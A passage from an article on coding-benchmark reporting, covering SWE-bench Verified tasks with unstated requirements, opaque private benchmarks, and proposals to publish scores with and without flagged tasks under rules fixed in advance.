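- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra worries about buyers as well as researchers. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model, without knowing that some tasks enforce unstated requirements. He wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1 percent on an internal coding test, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

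Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing scores with and without flagged tasks, but they warn that developers could exclude tasks selectively to inflate their results. By their figures, the leader on SWE-bench Verified can report 79.2, 84.1 or 90.8 percent depending on the rule. The score without flagged tasks is therefore useful only if every developer excludes the same tasks, preferably under a rule chosen before anyone saw the results. Wang and colleagues released the evidence for each finding so that others can dispute it.

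Publishing a list of unstated requirements lets later models train on it. This adds little risk for SWE-bench, since the original fixes are already public. For a private benchmark, the builders could publish only the number and types of such requirements and let an outside reviewer check the details.
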